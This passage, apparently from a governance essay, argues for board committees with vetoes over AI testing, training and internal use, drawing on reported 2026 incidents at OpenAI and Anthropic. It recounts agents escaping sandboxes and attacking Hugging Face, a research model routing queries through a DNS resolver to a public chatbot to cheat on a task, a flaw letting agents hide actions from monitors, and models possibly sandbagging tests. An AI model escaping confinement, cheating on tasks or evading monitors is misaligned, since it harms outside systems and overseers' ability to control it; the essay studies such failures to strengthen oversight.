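However, staff did receive an alarm on 27 June. They identified the evaluation that had triggered it and let that evaluation continue. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have expected them to pause it, because they had established that the activity was real. The rule is an improvement, but it still relies on staff to do what is expected, perhaps under deadline pressure. OpenAI describes fully automatic shutdown for severe cases as a goal.

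Somebody also has to decide when a pause ends. OpenAI's hacking tests had in effect stopped after the crash of 4 July, and the company restarted them while its incident leaders still misunderstood what had happened. If executives write and revise the standing conditions, they can loosen one that threatens a launch date. The *Times* account suggests that OpenAI's executives had already put speed ahead of monitoring.

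A committee could veto these choices without voting on individual tests. It could approve the conditions for any test that runs with reduced safeguards, and management would need its consent to weaken those conditions. Management could also need its approval for a restart after agents had escaped. An escape is a definite event, and engineers would already be writing an account of it that directors could read. Directors might have to vote more often than they would like, since an OpenAI employee told *TIME* that models had broken out of sandboxes before. The committee could limit its review to escapes that reached the internet or another company's systems.

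Delaying a restart also delays the tests that the company needs to learn what safeguards its models require. In this case a delay of a week or two would probably have been bearable, because OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype.

Even with this power, a committee might have approved the restart on 7 July, because the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board. They would have told the committee about a crashed service, a flaw engineers had blocked and credentials engineers had removed. To learn more, directors would have had to ask whether anyone in the company had seen agents behave this way before, and someone would have had to ask the team that saw it in May.

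## Starting a large training run: Anthropic's delay of November 2026

OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face only because OpenAI had already trained them. A committee with a veto over the start of pretraining could act earlier, before there was a model that could misbehave or weights that could be stolen. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, delayed the start of a large training run for safety reasons.

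### What Anthropic postponed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The key passage appears in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had decided that training them required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that the company mainly wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. He said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its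 latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic continued other work during the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It was also improving its pretraining data and the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning.

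The delay covered the pretraining of one model. Anthropic could still sell its existing models and train them further, and it had released two new ones on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches. One commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic really delayed the run because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins.

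It is also unclear who made the decision. Amodei wrote only that "we recently decided", and the published accounts mention no committee or vote. The board may at least have known about the delay. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the registration statement for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. American securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign that document. If the blog is right, most of Anthropic's directors signed a text that mentioned the delay five weeks before the public heard much about it. That would not show that they had approved the delay, or that they could have ordered it against management's wishes. On the public evidence, the delay was a choice by management, like OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, and does not count as a use of a safety veto.

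### What the delay cost

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. An estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports him to some extent. METR had recently examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks of late 2026 as it did in twelve weeks of late 2025. But Anthropic could keep improving its existing models during the delay, so it did not give up all progress for those six weeks.

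The financial cost depends on how the chips were used during the delay. If 100,000 chips, rented at an assumed $2 an hour each, sat idle for six weeks, the company would waste about $200 million. A developer with customers to serve and other models to train would rarely leave them idle, so the real loss is probably much smaller.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches. They ended the day up $14.57, or 15.9 percent, at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

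That rise can't be attributed to the delay, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was about to add Anthropic to some of them, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. According to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), the price had risen roughly 11 percent on the previous trading day and was up more than 3 percent before the market opened on 30 November. The stock had also been erratic since its debut on 19 November. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that it fell below its offer price and then recovered. And if the company had disclosed the delay in October, attentive investors already knew about it. The share price gives no sign that the delay lowered Anthropic's value, but one day's trading is not enough to show that the delay did the company no harm.

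### How a board could see a start coming

A large training run is hard to start on impulse. The company needs a budget and has to reserve a large block of chips that other teams want. Researchers then work towards a date, because the data, software and machines all have to be ready together. Each of these steps leaves a record that a committee could ask for. By comparison, OpenAI's staff could resume a hacking test in July within two days of repairing a crashed service.

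The records help only if somebody is obliged to pass them on in time, because a run may be over sooner than directors expect. Suppose that a run needs 10^26 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and that the company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose that they achieve 40 percent of that speed. Then:

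- speed of the whole cluster: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second
- length of the run: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If quarterly meetings are 91 days apart, a run that started the day after one meeting would finish about two months before the next. If the run were equally likely to start on any day of the quarter, there would be about a 68 percent chance (62/91) that no scheduled meeting fell during it. A bigger run doesn't have to take longer, because a company that wants to do ten times as many operations will usually try to get more chips.

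The timing of the committee's review should depend on the chip reservation rather than the meeting calendar. The rule could require management to notify the committee, say, six weeks before the reserved date and send its evidence two weeks later. That would be a light burden on a company that has been planning the run for months. The rule would also have to define when a run starts. Researchers usually train a series of small models to check a design before they commit the whole cluster, and a manager under pressure might describe the first weeks of the real run as another trial. A rule based on how many chips are in use would be harder to get around than one based on what the company calls the run.

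### Judging a model that does not exist

The main objection to a veto at this stage is that a committee would have less evidence about the model than at any later stage. Before the model exists, the committee would have only forecasts, and developers are not good at forecasting which abilities a model will have.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) traces how well OpenAI's models have predicted text and which abilities appeared as they improved. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he stressed that it was hard to know in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more of them soon, but says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Part-time directors can't predict them either, so a committee that tried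 to guess how dangerous the next model would be might refuse harmless runs and approve dangerous ones.

However, a committee can judge whether the company is ready without knowing what the model will be like. For example, both reasons Amodei gave for Anthropic's delay concern the company's own preparations and don't depend on testing the new model.

Security is the easier of the two to check. A committee could hire a firm to try to steal a large file from the training cluster. It could also ask how many employees have access to the weights and whether the company would notice if one of them began copying them. The committee can get these answers before training starts, and they matter from the first days of the run because a thief can steal a checkpoint as well as a finished model. Theft is also among the hardest things for a developer to reverse.

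Alignment is harder to judge in advance. Directors can ask what was wrong with the previous model, what in its training caused the fault, and whether the company has changed that part of the training. They can also ask whether the company's monitoring still works on its current models. Good answers would be reassuring about old faults, but a more capable model may have new ones. Security is therefore a stronger reason than alignment for a veto over the start of training.

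Before each new generation of models, somebody has to ask whether the company's security standard is still high enough. Anthropic delayed its run because it had decided that its existing standard was too low for the next generation. A committee could approve a standard once, as a standing condition, and let engineers confirm before each run that the company meets it. That would save time and may be enough for most runs, but it would not check whether the standard itself had become too low.

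Tech Trenches complains that the pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and that Anthropic decides what "satisfied" means. A committee outside management could improve on this by agreeing on a written standard for ending the delay when it begins, because in January, with the chips ready and competitors moving ahead, it will be tempting to conclude that the work has gone well.

### Size as a trigger

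A committee would need a rule for which training runs to look at. The obvious rule is size, measured by the number of operations, which is easy to count and which the company knows roughly in advance.

Two laws already use a training compute threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in the example above. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that it will. The cluster in the example would reach the European threshold in less than three days. A developer that counted the two weeks from that point could finish a run only a few times larger than the threshold before its notice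 was due. Neither law requires the developer to get permission before starting a run.

The size of a training run is an imperfect guide to the model's ability, though. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI does not publish these figures, so Epoch had to infer them, but its conclusion that GPT-5 took less is plausible. GPT-5 was still the more capable model, because OpenAI had found that it could gain more from reinforcement learning on a smaller base model than from another very large pretraining run. A committee that reviewed only runs larger than any before would have reviewed GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

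The California law deals with part of this problem by adding later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. But a model may then cross the threshold months after pretraining began, when it is too late to veto the start. A fixed threshold also allows more capable models as methods improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result, a limit of 10^26 operations allows a model that would previously have needed 2 × 10^26.

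A committee could also review any run that management expects to produce the company's most capable model. This second trigger would probably have covered GPT-5. It depends on an honest forecast, but the researchers will already have made one before committing months to a run. The size trigger would remain useful as a backstop because it does not depend on anyone's expectations.

### Amodei's proposal: a regulator that can block training

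Amodei's essay also outlines a law under which developers would assess the risks from alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models. According to Mathur, regulators could then block training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risks unacceptable. Amodei would block training beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He rejects a complete halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

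This would be a full safety veto, held by a body that the company neither appoints nor pays. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments are not enough because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. He also wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free, in most areas, to go further, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan on its own. It intends to carry out risk assessments for internal training and to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

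Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposal but doubts that it would constrain companies much. He asks who would audit the risk assessments and who would decide what they must contain, and he suspects that a determined company could game them. His worry is stronger at the start of training. A regulator can test a finished model and produce its own results, but before a run it would have to rely largely on the developer's own documents. Security is again the exception, because an agency could test it directly.

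### OpenAI's proposal: shared limits on capability

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which society could relax as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed that developers pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They want all developers to follow the same standards so that cautious ones do not fall behind, and they say that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

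OpenAI's version differs from Amodei's plan mainly in who decides. It depends on agreement among the companies, while Amodei's depends on law, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said that the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Without an outside enforcer, each company would have to hold itself to the limit. A board committee with a veto over training could enforce it, and would find this easier with a shared threshold than with one it had to invent.

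To measure capability, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The evaluators record the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

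log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower scores are better. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

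The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Free Press Journal report the scores Pachocki gave for several generations of OpenAI's models. The middle column of the table converts these scores into perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
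| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | More new abilities expected, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them would pass until they could understand and monitor their models better. One milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Diario TI reports that Amodei has welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

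Perplexity is unusually useful for deciding whether to start a run because developers can forecast it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A committee could therefore ask for the expected perplexity before the run began and compare it with the agreed limit.

The weaknesses are serious, and Pachocki concedes several of them. Developers train on different data and evaluate on different datasets, so a score of 0.76 at one company may not mean the same at another. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and a score does not translate directly into success at any particular task. Most importantly, step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity.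 The measure mostly reflects pretraining, so two models with the same score can differ greatly after reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity alone while its models became much more capable, as it could with a limit on the size of the pretraining run.

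## Continuing a training run: OpenAI's pauses of 2026

A committee has better evidence for stopping a training run at a checkpoint than it could have had before the run, because engineers can test the saved copy to measure what the model has learned so far. Nobody can run such a test on the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed. A run produces many checkpoints, though, so somebody has to choose which ones to test and decide in advance what result would be bad enough to stop the run.

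By 2024, several developers had rules for whether to continue a training run. The three early safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* all provide for testing during training as well as before and after deployment, and for halting development if the safeguards are not good enough.

### A test after every fourfold rise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also promised to check whether a model needed stronger safeguards by retesting it after each fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months.

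Effective compute is the computing power a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model with an older, fixed set of methods. If new methods make each operation twice as productive, a run of 10^26 operations counts as 2 × 10^26. The measure therefore rises with better methods as well as with more chips.

Suppose the last model a company tested took 10^25 operations, and its next model will take 2 × 10^26. The company uses the cluster from the earlier example, which performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, and its methods have not changed. The table shows when tests would be due under Anthropic's rule and under a stricter rule from OpenAI's first framework, adopted in 2023. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI planned to test at least once for every doubling.

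| Effective compute so far | Day of the run | Fourfold rule | Twofold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 6 | No test | Test |
| 4 × 10^25 | 12 | Test | Test |
| 8 × 10^25 | 23 | No test | Test |
| 1.6 × 10^26 | 46 | Test | Test |
| 2 × 10^26 | 58 | Run ends | Run ends |

The gaps between tests grow longer because each test comes only after the run has used several times as much computing power as it had at the previous test. Under the fourfold rule, the company would train for nearly five weeks, from day 12 to day 46, without a test. During that time the model would pass well beyond anything the company has built before.

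A dangerous ability could appear in such a gap. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the user's prompt, emerged fully as compute rose fivefold. The post concludes that a model's risks could plausibly change when compute rises threefold or less. That would make OpenAI's spacing the safer one, if the company could keep to it. This is an argument by analogy, since in-context learning is not itself dangerous, but nobody has shown that dangerous abilities emerge more slowly.

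Anthropic had tried to cover the gaps by designing its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger, which would leave time for the next test. But Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that margin. Anthropic could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts.

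Version 2, published in October 2024, lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late and argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a revision of Version 2, requires a full assessment if a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. Anthropic based the second condition on time because it could not measure how much those improvements add.

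Six months now looks like a long time between tests. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. By early August, it could no longer rule out that another of its models had reached the next level, at which its policy calls for safeguards during training. A company that tested every six months could have missed the whole transition.

Version 3, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes both roadmaps with detailed safety goals and reports estimating the risk from all its deployed models. It also dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

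In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free, as any company is, to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. A director who wanted to stop a run could have cited the old written pledge, but the new wording leaves the decision to management. Later that month Anthropic began giving regular briefings to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, and allowed it to request an outside review of the risk reports. These changes help the trust find out about a dangerous run but do not let it stop one.

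### High and Critical

OpenAI ties its stopping rule to what a model can do. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

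In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits attackers, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target with no human help beyond a general goal.

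OpenAI may continue training a High model if it secures the model properly, and needs further safeguards only before deployment. A Critical model needs them during development too, because it could do great damage from inside the company, and OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. If a model reached the Critical level, the company was to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

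This is the closest OpenAI's published policies come to a rule for stopping a run. But a test can find a Critical ability only in a model that already has it. So OpenAI would need to have the safeguards ready while its best model was still at High, or else stop and write them with a Critical model already on its computers.

### August: the pauses around Astra

The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face came from RL runs that OpenAI had begun in May and June. After OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

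OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it disclosed on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

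Meanwhile OpenAI was testing Astra, the model it would release in September as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns.

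The stricter requirements included stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, and network controls meant to hold even if an agent took over one service. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's workloads were still waiting to move to environments that met these requirements. OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work first, so the pause delayed that research less than the rest. The company described the cost and delay to its frontier research as great, but gave no figures.

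OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the first model to reach Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the hardest tasks from the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release and continued to hold back only some smaller experimental runs.

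### Safeguards written during the emergency

OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. When it declared Astra Critical, the framework was 17 months old and still did not specify safeguards for Critical models. Not For Private Gain accused OpenAI of improvising and argued that a framework the company revises after an incident is not serving its purpose.

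OpenAI could answer that it did what the framework asked. The framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified safeguards, and OpenAI published a list of them on 7 August and a longer one on 18 August. It also acted on a suspicion, more than three weeks before it was sure. But work on Astra that met the new controls never stopped, although the framework calls for a halt to further development and doesn't exempt any kind of development.

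The more important weakness is timing. A company that writes the standard during a halt also decides how long the halt will last, and it will be tempted to choose requirements it can meet soon. OpenAI had about six months' warning, from its first High model in February to its finding on Astra in August. A committee with a veto over continued training could have refused to let any High model train further after, say, the end of May unless OpenAI had put the Critical standard in writing. Directors could have enforced that deadline without any test results.

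Nobody outside OpenAI is well placed to enforce the rule on halting. The company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with California and European law. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only in some cases. As Not For Private Gain points out, California can penalise OpenAI for violating this framework, but the commitment to stop developing a Critical model appears only in the older document. If management ignored that commitment, the board's committee would be the most obvious body to object.

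### September: a run that did not stop by itself

OpenAI's next pause came after a research model got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. The model's training task was to identify the writer of a blog post from a set of clues. It was allowed to search a stored copy of the web, but not the live internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's account, the search tool returned nothing useful, and the model guessed that the task came from a known benchmark. It downloaded the benchmark's data from the stored web and looked for the answer there.

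When that failed too, the agent tested its network access. A direct request to a public chatbot failed, but the agent found that the training environment's DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, could still reach the internet. It used the resolver to pass questions to the chatbot, and eventually got back the answer that the capital of France is Paris. It then sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked for ways to reach more of the web.

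OpenAI's monitoring caught this quickly, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff confused about whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's August rule allows 30 minutes for a severe alert.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The company expected to need more pauses as AI developed.

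Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its services. They used these to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a fairly limited assurance.

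Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI counts 11 days from the start of the pause, so it began on 20 September, when staff stopped the affected run. If the wider pause began only with the announcement on 25 September, it lasted about six days. Wire copy in EdexLive and in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the original incident to 2 September. This is probably an error, because 20 September fits both OpenAI's account of the incident and its 11-day count.

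The public learned of the restart three weeks late, on 23 October, from a post reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had disclosed further weaknesses that a pilot review had found earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

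### Safety cases for training

While the September pause was in force, OpenAI proposed that developers produce safety cases before continuing frontier RL runs. The practice comes from other industries. Regulators of energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally told companies which design rules to follow. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that companies could obey every rule without asking whether the whole system was safe. With a safety case, the company must argue convincingly that the whole system is safe, and the system is treated as unsafe until it does.

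*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The developer states an objective, such as keeping the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. It argues that the system meets the objective, gives evidence for each step of the argument, and sets out the scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. An independent reviewer examines the case before it goes to the decision-makers, who may be a board of directors. The paper deals mainly with deployment but suggests that safety cases could also inform decisions about training.

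The scope matters most for a model that is still changing. In one example, Buhl and colleagues allow further training that uses up to a tenth of the pretraining compute. Beyond that, the safety case lapses and the developer has to write another. A committee could likewise make its approval of a run expire after a fixed amount of training.

OpenAI's proposal covers only RL training. It says developers should train models not to cheat at their tasks, confine them so that they cannot escape, and monitor them so that a serious alert automatically pauses the run. The Indian Express reports more specific recommendations. Developers should keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity and check whether models recognise when they are being tested. The software that rewards a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide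 its intentions.

OpenAI conceded that it would be difficult to make these safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of ability. Nobody can yet calculate what a model will do with an ability it acquires next month, the way a reactor's designers can calculate how its materials behave under heat and pressure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent. Even in older industries, there is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and critics there have warned of false assurance because a good safety case is hard to write and review.

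The safety case for the run that failed on 20 September assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect the access. The safety case did not prevent the incident, but because OpenAI had written down its assumptions, it could tell at once that the argument for continuing the run no longer held. A rule requiring a run to stop whenever one of its stated assumptions fails would have given the staff on duty a clear instruction.

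OpenAI has since moved towards such a system. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI says it can now halt research workloads within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, although it is unclear who approves these cases or whether the board's committee ever sees them.

### What a pause leaves in place

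A pause is easy to reverse because engineers can load the saved checkpoint and continue training from the same point, as OpenAI did on 28 August and again on 1 October. The company loses time and some use of its chips, but it keeps everything the model has learned. This makes a pause much easier to request than a cancellation when directors are unsure.

The same fact limits what a pause can achieve. Stopping training prevents the model from becoming more dangerous and gives the company time, but it doesn't reduce the danger the model already poses. Astra could break into a well-defended browser whether or not OpenAI was still training it. During a pause, a thief could still steal the checkpoint, and an employee could still use it.

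A committee that orders a pause therefore needs to specify what must stop. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer applied to RL training on models intended for deployment, with separate restrictions on other work. In September OpenAI also stopped evaluations and any tool use by its most capable models, so that pause covered the existing models as well as their further training. For a Critical model, a committee would also want to know who could copy the weights during the pause. OpenAI's measures of 7 August had included stronger protection and encryption of the weights.

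The company can go further and abandon the model. After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI did not explain why, but the penalty evidently had not been enough to stop the model from looking for a way out. A company that abandons a checkpoint loses everything it spent on training since the last one it still trusts. This loss grows as the run continues, so a committee that intends to refuse should do so early.

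### Stopping by rule, restarting by vote

Directors are poorly placed to judge checkpoints themselves. In the example above, even the looser schedule requires two tests during a single run, and the results are hard to interpret. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model cannot hack, that the testers did not draw out its full ability, or that it recognised the test and held back. A specialist might need weeks to tell which explanation is right, and a part-time director would have to rely on the specialist's judgment.

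OpenAI's directors do not seem to have stopped its training runs. The company's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have received briefings, but OpenAI presents the pauses as the company's own decisions.

Standing conditions are better than votes for deciding when to stop a run, as they are for testing. Staff can lose a lot of time when they are unsure whether a stop is justified, as happened in the September run. A committee could approve the conditions before a run begins. They would specify how far training may go between tests, which results end it, and which assumptions in the safety case must remain true.

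Restarting is a different kind of decision, because management chooses the date, and by then engineers have usually written down what went wrong and what they have changed. OpenAI had 21 days between its first finding on Astra and the restart of the large run, and 11 days between the September incident and the resumption of training. If meetings were quarterly, the chance of one falling in the first period would be about 23 percent (21/91), and in the second about 12 percent. But waiting a few more days for a special meeting would have done no harm. The nuclear industry similarly uses hold points, which are stages that an operator may not pass without the regulator's consent.

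A committee could divide the decisions as follows.

| What happens during the run | Immediate effect | Who may let training continue |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled test finds nothing new | None | Research leaders |
| A scheduled test is overdue | The run stops | Research leaders, after the test |
| The company cannot rule out a Critical ability | The run stops and access to the checkpoint narrows | The committee |
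| An assumption in the safety case fails | The run stops | The committee, if the model reached an outside system; otherwise the safety team |

As with the conditions for testing, any weakening of the written standard would need the committee's approval. Under this scheme, the committee would have voted on Astra in August, on the restart in October, and on few other publicly known occasions. Each time, the directors could have asked to see the standard, the results of the attacks on OpenAI's research environments, and an outside evaluator's opinion of both.

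Management could satisfy the committee more easily if both had agreed in advance on what would end a pause. Anthropic did something similar internally in August, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Anthropic chose those criteria itself, but a committee could just as easily approve such a list.

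If restarting a run requires a vote by the directors, engineers may hesitate to stop it, since a false alarm could delay the company by a week. In September the staff on duty were already unsure whether to end the run, and the prospect of a board meeting might have made them slower to act. An automatic stop largely avoids this problem, because staff do not have to choose between stopping the run and keeping to the schedule.

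## Internal deployment: use inside the company before release

Pausing a training run does not stop employees from using the model in its current state. Developers are usually the first to use their own models for real work, often weeks or months before any customer can. At that stage, a model may have wider permissions than the public version ever gets, and far fewer outsiders can see what it does.

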